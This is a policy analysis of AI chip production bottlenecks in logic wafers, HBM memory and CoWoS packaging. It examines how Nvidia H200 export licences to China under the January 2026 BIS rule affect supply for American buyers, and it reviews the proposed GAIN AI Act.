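Nvidia can reassign a memory stack in its warehouse almost immediately. Reassigning factory capacity takes longer because the manufacturer has to change its production plan and has usually promised that capacity to a customer. IFP reports that memory makers negotiate volumes and prices 6 to 12 months ahead. Customers for TSMC's most advanced processes usually start talks two to three years before production, and some pay in advance.

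Production time also delays a switch from one chip to another. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is complete about 10 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before. A factory cannot turn a half-finished H200 die into a Rubin die, so a change of plan affects only wafers it hasn't started. New memory also has to pass the customer's tests.

A short run of H200s would therefore reduce B200 output first, because both chips use the same memory stacks. A run lasting many months would also affect Rubin and other companies' chips, as manufacturers adjusted their production.

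Large customers have some freedom to move capacity between their own chips because they often reserve it before choosing the exact product. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubin while it waited for China to approve imports, according to IFP. Moving capacity between two companies is harder, since one of them has to give up its reservation or the manufacturer has to build more.

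### How the scarcest input sets output

As with the steps in making an HBM stack, the input that runs out first limits the production of finished chips. For one chip model,

output = the smallest of *W* ÷ *w*, *S* ÷ *s* and *P* ÷ *p*

*W*, *S* and *P* are the supplies of logic wafers, HBM stacks and packaging wafers. The lowercase letters are the amounts each chip needs.

The B200 provides realistic proportions. Epoch AI estimates that it has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and that about 60 percent of such dies work. A standard wafer fits about 65 dies, of which about 39 work, enough for 19 chips. For easier arithmetic, suppose each chip needs one-twentieth of a logic wafer, eight stacks and one-sixteenth of a packaging wafer. The monthly supply is 6,000 logic wafers, 800,000 stacks and 7,000 packaging wafers.

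| Supply | Chips that logic allows | Chips that memory allows | Chips that packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting supply | 120,000 | 100,000 | 112,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 more logic wafers | 140,000 | 100,000 | 112,000 | 100,000 |
| 160,000 more stacks | 120,000 | 120,000 | 112,000 | 112,000 |
| 160,000 more stacks and 500 more packaging wafers | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

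The extra logic wafers do not raise output, because the factory already has 1,000 more than it can use. The extra memory stacks increase memory supply by 20 percent but output by only 12 percent, because packaging becomes the new limit.

The scarcest input also determines how much making one chip reduces production of another. An H200 uses three-quarters as many memory stacks as a B200 but only half as many logic dies, so it displaces less B200 production when logic dies are scarcest than when memory is. If the H200 used only inputs in surplus, it would displace none.

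### How Epoch AI measured the bottleneck

The most detailed public evidence on these inputs comes from a dataset that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated the figures because these companies do not disclose how many wafers and memory stacks they use.

It first estimated, mainly from revenue, how many chips each company made each quarter. It then assigned the components to the earlier weeks when factories probably used them, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold. These included about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

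The next step converted chips into components. For logic, the calculation was

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Here "chips per wafer" means the number of chips a wafer could supply if every die worked. The formula includes packaging yield because a failed package usually destroys the logic dies and memory inside it.

Finally, Epoch AI compared these amounts with world supply, using a different method for each input:

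- **Logic wafers.** It divided TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC had 90 percent of the market, which gives a world total of about 445,000.
- **Packaging.** It took analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between.
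- **Memory.** It measured supply in dollars, starting from Micron's figures for the whole HBM market of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next quarter. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. The four designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

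Memory supply tightened over the same period. The four designers bought about two-thirds of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 97 percent by the last quarter of 2025, which left few other buyers for them to outbid. Leading-edge logic wafers were easier to obtain because the four designers used only about 11 percent of them and could outbid phone and computer companies for more.

Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of component costs at the end of 2025. The range is 60 to 67 percent if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and 54 to 73 percent if errors in all the costs push memory's share in the same direction.

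The four designers' high share of an input does not prove that the input is scarce. The rest may be spare capacity, or it may have gone to companies outside the dataset, such as Meta and Microsoft. The designers' share of HBM also grew partly because memory makers lost Chinese buyers after the export ban of December 2024. Memory makers' statements that they had sold out are therefore important supporting evidence of scarcity.

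The evidence that the packaging shortage eased is more mixed. TSMC's management said CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, even though Epoch AI's figures show more spare capacity after March 2025. The type of packaging may explain some of the difference. Industry reports described stocks of CoWoS-S building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained tight because of demand for Blackwell. At that point, packaging an H200 would have taken little capacity from the B200 unless TSMC could have converted CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L.

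Controlling finished chips after production can block their sale, but it cannot free the packaging capacity and memory already used to make them. Nvidia wrote down its stock of H20s, the reduced-performance chip for China, when the United States began to require a licence in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this stock was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, and that most of them entered packaging between December 2024 and February 2025, when CoWoS was almost fully booked.

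### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives 90 percent ranges based on 10,000 simulations, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as yield and wafer price. The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on assumptions about when factories used each component. The 99 percent figure for packaging and the 97 percent figure for memory come from quarters that Epoch AI identifies as especially sensitive to those assumptions.

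Outside estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 imply that Epoch AI's are 4 to 13 percent too high, depending on the quarter. The estimates are not fully independent, since the analysts use many of the same company disclosures.

Epoch AI's own estimates also differ slightly. Its detailed method puts the four designers' share of advanced logic at about 7 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2025. A separate estimate, which assumes a longer delay between making a logic die and shipping the chip, puts the 2025 share at about 12 percent. It also puts their share of packaging above 90 percent, compared with 87 percent in the detailed method. In both estimates, the four designers use most of the packaging but only a small share of the advanced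 logic.

The dataset ends in December 2025, and as of June 2026 the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed no updates since the initial release. Evidence on the bottleneck in 2026 comes mostly from TSMC and industry analysts.

### Packaging in 2026

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that the packaging shortage was easing and that wafer production had become the main limit. They pointed out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for chips whose wafers it cannot supply. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent early in the year to about 10 percent by the end.

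In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about a competing Intel process, which he welcomed because extra packaging capacity elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. The shortage may have been shrinking, as TrendForce expected, but Wei's first-hand statement is good evidence that it was still limiting some customers in July.

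One customer may also have wafers waiting for packaging while another has packaging reserved but too little memory. According to IFP, Nvidia booked more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output for 2026, while TSMC was reportedly unable to give Google all the packaging it wanted.

### Why 3-nanometre wafers may be the next limit

AI used a small share of advanced logic in 2024 and 2025, partly because Nvidia's chips were still made with the 5-nanometre family of processes, while phones and computers used most of the 3-nanometre output. Rubin, the MI355X, the TPU v7 and Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre wafers, as do many of the processors and networking chips used alongside them in data centres.

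Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. If AI companies took every remaining wafer, their 3-nanometre supply would grow by about two-thirds in 2026 but only about 16 percent in 2027. These estimates are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11 percent, which covers both process families and excludes the surrounding chips.

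Phones are the most likely source of extra wafers, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. But those Rubins would also need 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, and if memory makers could not supply them, the extra wafers would not increase the number of finished chips.

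TSMC's main constraint on new wafer output is cleanroom space, as it is for the memory makers. Chiam and colleagues expected in March that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for two years. Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call gives the following schedule for new 3-nanometre factories:

- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027
- a further factory in Tainan: first half of 2028
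- Japan: 2028

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment. It expects to more than double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometre family in 2027, and phone makers that move to 2-nanometre chips will free some 3-nanometre wafers for AI.

Demand is harder to judge than supply. IFP reports that Wei said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times the available capacity. In July 2026, however, he told investors that customers' forecasts add up to more than the real total, even if each customer is honest. TSMC checks the progress of data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Wei said in October that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

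A severe 3-nanometre shortage is likely in 2027, but it may not be what limits production of every chip. Memory makers have already committed most of their 2027 output, so a designer with enough wafers could still be short of HBM. Logic wafers are more likely to become the scarcest input if HBM supply grows faster than expected or the new TSMC factories open late.

### What a moving bottleneck means for export rules

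A rule that protects domestic supply by testing for only one input can become outdated within a year. A packaging test written in early 2025 would have addressed the main shortage at the time, but by December it would have missed the memory shortage. A test based only on HBM could allow an export that uses scarce 3-nanometre wafers. If memory became plentiful, it could also block an export that would not harm domestic buyers.

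The unit used to measure memory also matters. The H200 has six stacks and Trainium3 has four, but each chip has 48 DRAM dies and 144 gigabytes in total. A limit on the number of stacks would treat the H200 as using 50 percent more memory, and would encourage designers to use taller stacks. Counting gigabytes would avoid this problem, but would still not account for the extra wafer area that HBM4 needs.

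These problems matter less when the aim is to deny computing power to a rival. A ban on HBM can limit Chinese chip production even when the rest of the world has plenty, if China cannot make enough itself or buy it elsewhere. The relevant limit is then the scarcest input in China, which may differ from the scarcest input for American companies.

To protect domestic buyers, a regulator would need to check all three inputs and know which one was limiting production at the time. Public data arrive too late, since Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 appeared in May 2026. TSMC and the memory makers have more current information, but a licence applicant such as Nvidia cannot see their commitments to other customers. The regulator would have to ask the suppliers directly before production starts, while the suppliers can still give the capacity to someone else.

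## The H200 licences and the trade-off between China and American buyers

Since January 2026, companies exporting Nvidia's H200 to China have had to show that the sales do not reduce American supply. The H200 competes with newer chips for memory, logic wafers and packaging, so its licences show how well a control on finished chips can protect American buyers.

### From approval to halt

In November 2025 the Trump administration decided against exporting a version of Blackwell to China, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A month later the president approved the older H200. Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the decision, and that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25 percent of the sales. The government collects its share as a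 tariff, so Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, into the United States before sending them to China.

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, enough to roughly match the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. It restarted production and made about 250,000 more by early March, according to IFP. It then reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's import approval. Within weeks Huang announced that production had restarted.

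BIS approved about ten Chinese buyers, but few chips reached the mainland. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described limited deliveries under Chinese import licences. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

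On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October but had no current plans to sell more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits alone could explain it, but Huang had also resigned the week before, and BIS had just issued its rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

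Congress is still investigating. House members questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private in early December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

### Would H200 sales hold back Huawei?

Supporters argue that the sales weaken Huawei, Nvidia's main competitor in China. A Chinese company that buys H200s may buy fewer Huawei chips, leaving Huawei less money to develop better ones. The buyer's engineers also keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware, which makes switching later harder. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's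 exit* (2026).

This argument works only if an H200 replaces a Huawei chip. IFP objected in December 2025 that Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so H200s would add to China's computing power and replace very few Huawei chips. It estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and that Huawei would have no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, imports can lower its prices but not the number of chips it sells.

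Prices in China support IFP's view. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. In a shortage that severe, a buyer who obtains an H200 is unlikely to cancel a Huawei order. Imports large enough to end the shortage could reduce Huawei's sales, but Beijing has not allowed them.

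IFP also predicted that Beijing would protect Chinese chipmakers whatever the United States did, but Beijing went further than IFP expected. IFP had assumed that Chinese companies could buy H200s in large numbers, since no restriction existed at the time. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For running models, officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors. That reserves much of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, so American sales can do little to hold them back.

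Beijing's limits also reduced the risk that opponents of the sales were worried about. IFP had estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut this lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A few deliveries of 10,000 chips have a far smaller effect.

### What exporters must certify

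The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now decides case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The H200, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is within both limits, and so is AMD's MI325X.

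An applicant must show that its exports meet three conditions on supply:

- They will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits", allowing for normal lead times.
- They will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced circuits for end users in the United States.
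- The total TPP of that chip model sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale.

Every H200 has the same TPP, so the 50 percent cap works as a limit on the number of chips. IFP estimates it from sales of about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, with 75 percent of them in the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 787,500 chips

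The same method gives about 29,600 for the MI325X. Because Nvidia and AMD do not publish these sales, IFP gives a range for the two chips' combined limit, from 817,000 to about one million.

The cap prevents Nvidia from filling orders for two million chips, but it is based on each chip's past American sales and does not change with the supply of memory. An older chip that once sold well therefore has a large allowance even when its memory is sold out.

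The other two conditions do address scarcity, but they are open to interpretation. If a shortage has already stretched delivery times to a year, an applicant could argue that a year is now a normal lead time. They also protect use in the United States rather than American companies in general. A data centre that an American company builds abroad may not be covered, although IFP thinks it could qualify if it serves users in the United States.

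### Do the conditions cover memory?

None of the three supply conditions mentions memory. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS treats memory as a feature of the chip, limiting its bandwidth and asking the applicant to state its capacity.

The first condition still covers memory indirectly because it forbids delay whatever the cause. If using HBM3E stacks for Chinese H200s delays an American customer's B200s, Nvidia has broken the condition even though the scarce input was memory. The same would apply to an American order for gaming graphics cards, which also count as advanced-node circuits. Reports cited by IFP said Nvidia would cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips.

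But this condition protects only orders for the applicant's own products. If Nvidia buys HBM3E stacks that Google needed for its TPU v7, Google's chips are late and Nvidia has still met the condition.

The second condition also protects other companies' chips, but it refers to "foundry capacity", which the rule does not define. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM to their own designs, so their DRAM lines are not foundries in the ordinary sense. IFP reads the term more broadly because the export regulations define advanced-node integrated circuits to include some DRAM, such as dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, and IFP counts HBM as included. But that definition only determines which products are advanced, not whether a memory factory is a foundry.

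On the more natural reading, then, the rule protects memory supply for Nvidia's American customers but probably not for the customers of its competitors.

The day before the rule took effect, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the memory problem in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He welcomed the supply conditions but doubted that Nvidia could meet them. He wrote that the H200 uses HBM3E, as do Blackwell products such as the GB300, and that all three memory makers expected shortages throughout 2026. Chinese orders exceeded Nvidia's stock by about 1.3 million chips, which Nvidia would have to build with memory that American customers could have used. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 25 January on how much HBM3E was available and how this affected licence approvals.

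The argument is sound for newly made chips, but two details weaken it. The GB300 contains B300 chips, whose 12-high stacks cannot go into an H200, so the two products compete only for factory capacity. The cap also limits how many new chips Nvidia could export. If the cap is 787,500, as IFP estimates, Nvidia could have supplied 700,000 from stock and needed only 87,500 of the about 250,000 new chips it made.

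In July Kessler called the quantity of H200s shipped "trivial". That is reassuring about China's computing power, but it does not answer Moolenaar, because making an H200 uses the same amount of memory whether the chip is shipped to China or stays in a warehouse.

### How officials reviewed the applications

The conditions depend heavily on the applicant's word. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's performance, but the rule has no equivalent check on supply. Nvidia certifies that it will cause no delay or diversion and provides supporting data, and BIS may verify this by any method it considers appropriate. Because Nvidia cannot see its suppliers' commitments to other customers, IFP lists questions for BIS to ask the suppliers as well.

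BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received licences for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

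BIS approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies requested. The number approved is within IFP's estimated range for the cap, so the cap may have determined how many chips BIS approved, while the tests for delay and diversion had little effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the total may include models other than the H200 and MI325X.

Other reports raise doubts about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. In December, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around export controls. The Commerce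 Department replied that Kessler had made the controls "stronger than ever before", according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

The claims about pressure come from unnamed sources, and Mast's accusation is disputed. If they are right, checks on the supply conditions would have suffered particularly, because doing them properly means questioning companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which takes time.

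### Existing stock and new production

IFP's March 2026 study examined whether exporting H200s harms American buyers, treating chips Nvidia already has separately from chips it would have to make. It found only weak public evidence of harm from exporting existing stock. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. By then Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s and a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells.

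Rental prices suggest more demand. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, and Nvidia said that cloud companies had rented out even older chips. This is compatible with weak sales, because an H200 already running in a data centre is valuable when computing power is short, but a company with space and electricity for one more chip would usually prefer a Blackwell.

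Chinese customers reportedly paid about $27,000 per H200, while American online sellers asked $30,000 to $34,000. Some large buyers may have paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP would count an export as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the Chinese price but could not get it. BIS's rule is narrower on this point because it protects orders from delay, so it does not cover customers who never ordered because the American price was too high.

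The evidence on new production is much stronger. IFP sets three conditions for a diversion of capacity: the Chinese and American chips share an input, that input is scarce, and the chipmaker would otherwise have used it for American customers. The H200 shares inputs with every leading American AI chip, and its memory was sold out for 2026. Micron, for example, said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand.

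The best evidence for the last condition is Nvidia's reported decision in March to move TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubin. About 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so American data centres would probably have received most of those chips.

### How much computing power American buyers lose

IFP's main calculation compares the H200, with six HBM3E stacks, and the B200, with eight of the same type. If memory makers cannot produce any more stacks, each H200 costs

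6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200

and 100,000 H200s cost 75,000 B200s. The B200 is also faster. On 8-bit numbers, without the sparsity technique, it performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200. The computing power lost to American buyers, divided by the amount China gains, is

0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

IFP describes its figures as the maximum trade-off because they assume that HBM supply cannot grow at all. Suppose instead that a share *s* of the memory for the H200s comes from additional output. Then

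ratio = 1.7 × (1 − *s*)

If a fifth of the memory is additional (*s* = 0.2), American buyers lose about 1.4 times as much as China gains. They lose more than China gains unless *s* is above about 0.41.

Only output caused by the H200 orders counts towards *s*. Samsung planned to expand its HBM capacity by nearly half during 2026, but it would have done so without these orders, and American companies could have bought the extra memory. Any HBM beyond that would have had to come mainly from ordinary DRAM lines, whose output was also in short supply, so *s* was probably small in 2026. It could be larger after new factories open.

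The ratio also depends on which input is scarce, which chip the H200 displaces and how the buyer uses it. The B300, for example, has taller memory stacks than the H200. If stacks are scarce, each H200 displaces 0.75 of a B300, the same fraction as for the B200. If DRAM dies are scarce, each H200 displaces only half a B300, because the H200 has 6 × 8 = 48 dies and the B300 has 8 × 12 = 96. The B300 is about as fast as the B200 on 8-bit numbers, so the ratio then falls to 1.1.

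| Scarce input | Chip displaced | Measure of computing power | Chips lost per H200 | Ratio | *s* at which the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | B200 | 8-bit arithmetic | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| HBM stacks | B200 | Memory bandwidth | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Logic dies | B200 | 8-bit arithmetic | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| DRAM dies | B300 | 8-bit arithmetic | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| DRAM dies | B300 | 4-bit arithmetic | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.71 |

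The bandwidth row, which uses Nvidia's figure of 8 terabytes per second for the B200, is the better guide for running large models. The last row compares the B300 using 4-bit numbers, which it processes at three times its 8-bit speed, with the H200, which has to use 8-bit numbers. IFP wrote in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet known to train large models with 4-bit numbers, so the 3.4 in that row is more a possible future figure than a present one.

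The same correction applies to other chips with 12-high stacks. IFP calculates that when an H200 displaces AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, the computing power lost is nearly twice what the H200 provides. Counting dies instead of stacks reduces both ratios by a third, to about 1.3.

All these ratios assume that every displaced chip would have gone to the United States. If only 75 percent would have, in line with the American share of existing computing power, IFP's 1.7 becomes 1.3 and the two ratios of 1.1 fall to about 0.85. American buyers therefore may or may not lose more computing power than China gains, but under a full shortage the two amounts are similar. BIS's rule forbids any delay to an American order, even if American buyers would lose less than China gains.

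### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia denies that American customers lose anything. In September 2025, when it opposed the GAIN AI bill, which would give American buyers priority, it said it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. In December it told Reuters that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States. Applicants under the January policy also have to certify to BIS that they will not delay supply to American customers.

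The denial is plausible for the old stock, which few Americans wanted to buy. For the 250,000 newer chips, its plausibility depends on where Nvidia got the inputs, and IFP considers two possibilities. If Nvidia used memory and TSMC capacity it had already reserved, it made fewer Blackwell or Rubin chips. All the large American cloud companies buy these, and a company such as xAI, which uses Nvidia chips almost exclusively, would have had the fewest alternatives. If Nvidia bought additional memory and capacity, it could have supplied its own customers in full, but Google, Amazon or AMD would have had less. In that case, Nvidia's statement could be true even though American buyers as a whole lost chips.

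Kress's comments in November also fit poorly with the idea that sales to China do not harm other customers. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the new rule on foreign data centres could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. According to Technopolis News, Kress expected no harm to overall revenue because customers were waiting for newer chips such as Rubin. If other customers will take whatever Chinese companies cannot buy, sales to Chinese companies were keeping those customers waiting, at least where the chips share inputs.

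### Why a licence comes too late to save memory

Once a packaging company has joined memory to an H200's logic die, nobody can reuse the memory stacks in a B200. If BIS then refuses an export licence, American customers can buy the finished H200, but not the B200 that Nvidia could have made instead.

The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia produced by early March contain 1.5 million memory stacks, enough for 187,500 B200s. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks between packaging and shipping, so even the last of these chips would have entered packaging around early January, before BIS's rule took effect. The export review therefore came too late to affect whether Nvidia made these chips, though it could still affect who received them.

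The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in November had as much memory as 450,000 B200s, and neither China nor the United States was using them. Most may have come from Nvidia's old stock, which it had largely built before Trump approved the sales. In that case, the approval did not divert their memory from newer chips. But any that Nvidia built in 2026 used memory that would otherwise have gone into newer chips for American buyers, and they gave China no computing power.

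Nvidia could have made the sales it reported entirely from existing stock. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for about 89,000 H200s, or 13 percent of the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. The number may be lower, because "Hopper data centre products" could include complete servers. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so most of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

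A licence rule can still discourage production, because a company that expects a refusal has less reason to build the chips. Nvidia stopped its production run in March when it was unsure of Beijing's approval, and doubt about an American licence could have the same effect. But a company that expects approval, or is willing to risk a refusal, can use scarce memory months before it has to certify anything.

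BIS could reduce this problem without giving up control of finished chips. For H200s already in stock, it would only need to check whether American customers want them at the price offered to China. For new H200s, it could require approval before Nvidia commits memory to them, or refuse licences for any chip packaged after a set date. IFP recommends a milder version, in which officials examine every H200 made since January for its effect on production capacity. That would discourage further production runs, but it would not recover the memory used in chips already built.

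## Proposals to reserve chips or memory for American buyers

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act to give American buyers first claim on AI chips meant for China. Congress never passed the bill, but the supply conditions in the January H200 rule draw on it. Banks's office says the rule adopted the bill's core principles, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). A successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is now part of the annual defence bill.

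Carmakers, retailers and internet companies have asked for help with a shortage of ordinary DRAM. They are American buyers too, but they compete with AI companies for the same memory wafers.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) makes exporters responsible for giving American buyers priority. It applies to sales to Hong Kong, Macau and the countries on two Commerce Department lists, which include China, Russia and Iran. It also covers sales to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places.

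The bill covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with a high performance density. It also covers any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. This would include chips like the H20, which combined reduced arithmetic performance with fast memory. Gaming cards are exempt.

To obtain a licence, the exporter has to certify that it gave Americans a right of first refusal, which has five parts:

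- The exporter advertised the chips publicly for at least 15 days.
- It gave preference to any American who asked for any quantity on the terms offered and took material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days.
- It has no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one.
- It cannot reasonably foresee that making and exporting the chips will cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American orders, in the 12 months after the export.
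- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to refuse any application without this certificate.

The bill does not cap prices. Chinese customers reportedly paid about $27,000 for an H200 when American online sellers were asking $30,000 or more, and under the bill an American buyer could have insisted on the Chinese price. But if a Chinese company offered $40,000, an American buyer would have to match it to use the right of first refusal. A backlog of American orders could still block the sale to the Chinese company.

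The bill's effect therefore depends largely on which chips are "comparable", a term it does not define. At the end of 2025 Nvidia had few American customers for the H200 but a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells. The bill would probably have stopped H200 exports if a Blackwell is comparable to an H200; otherwise Nvidia could have exported its old stock after a few weeks' notice. Orders count as a backlog only if the seller cannot fill them within commercially standard lead times, so a long shortage could weaken this test, as it could weaken the January rule.

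The bill also has a timing gap because its forecast covers the 12 months after export, while Nvidia commits memory to an H200 before packaging, weeks or months before export. If the production run has already displaced Blackwells, only the backlog test can detect the loss. The backlog and capacity tests do not mention memory, and an exporter only has to consider what it knows. Nvidia would not necessarily know that its order had taken memory from Google.

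### Support, opposition and defeat

Supporters wanted to help buyers who lack the purchasing power of the largest companies. An early version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), names small businesses, startups and universities among the Americans who should be in the best position to use AI. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) had sponsors from both parties, including Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

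Opponents doubted that giving American buyers priority would strengthen American AI. *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that the policy could harm American innovation and recommends expanding domestic capacity faster. Priority could, for example, reduce the foreign sales that pay for Nvidia's research. This concern is serious when chips are plentiful, but in 2026 Nvidia expected other customers to make up for lost Chinese sales.

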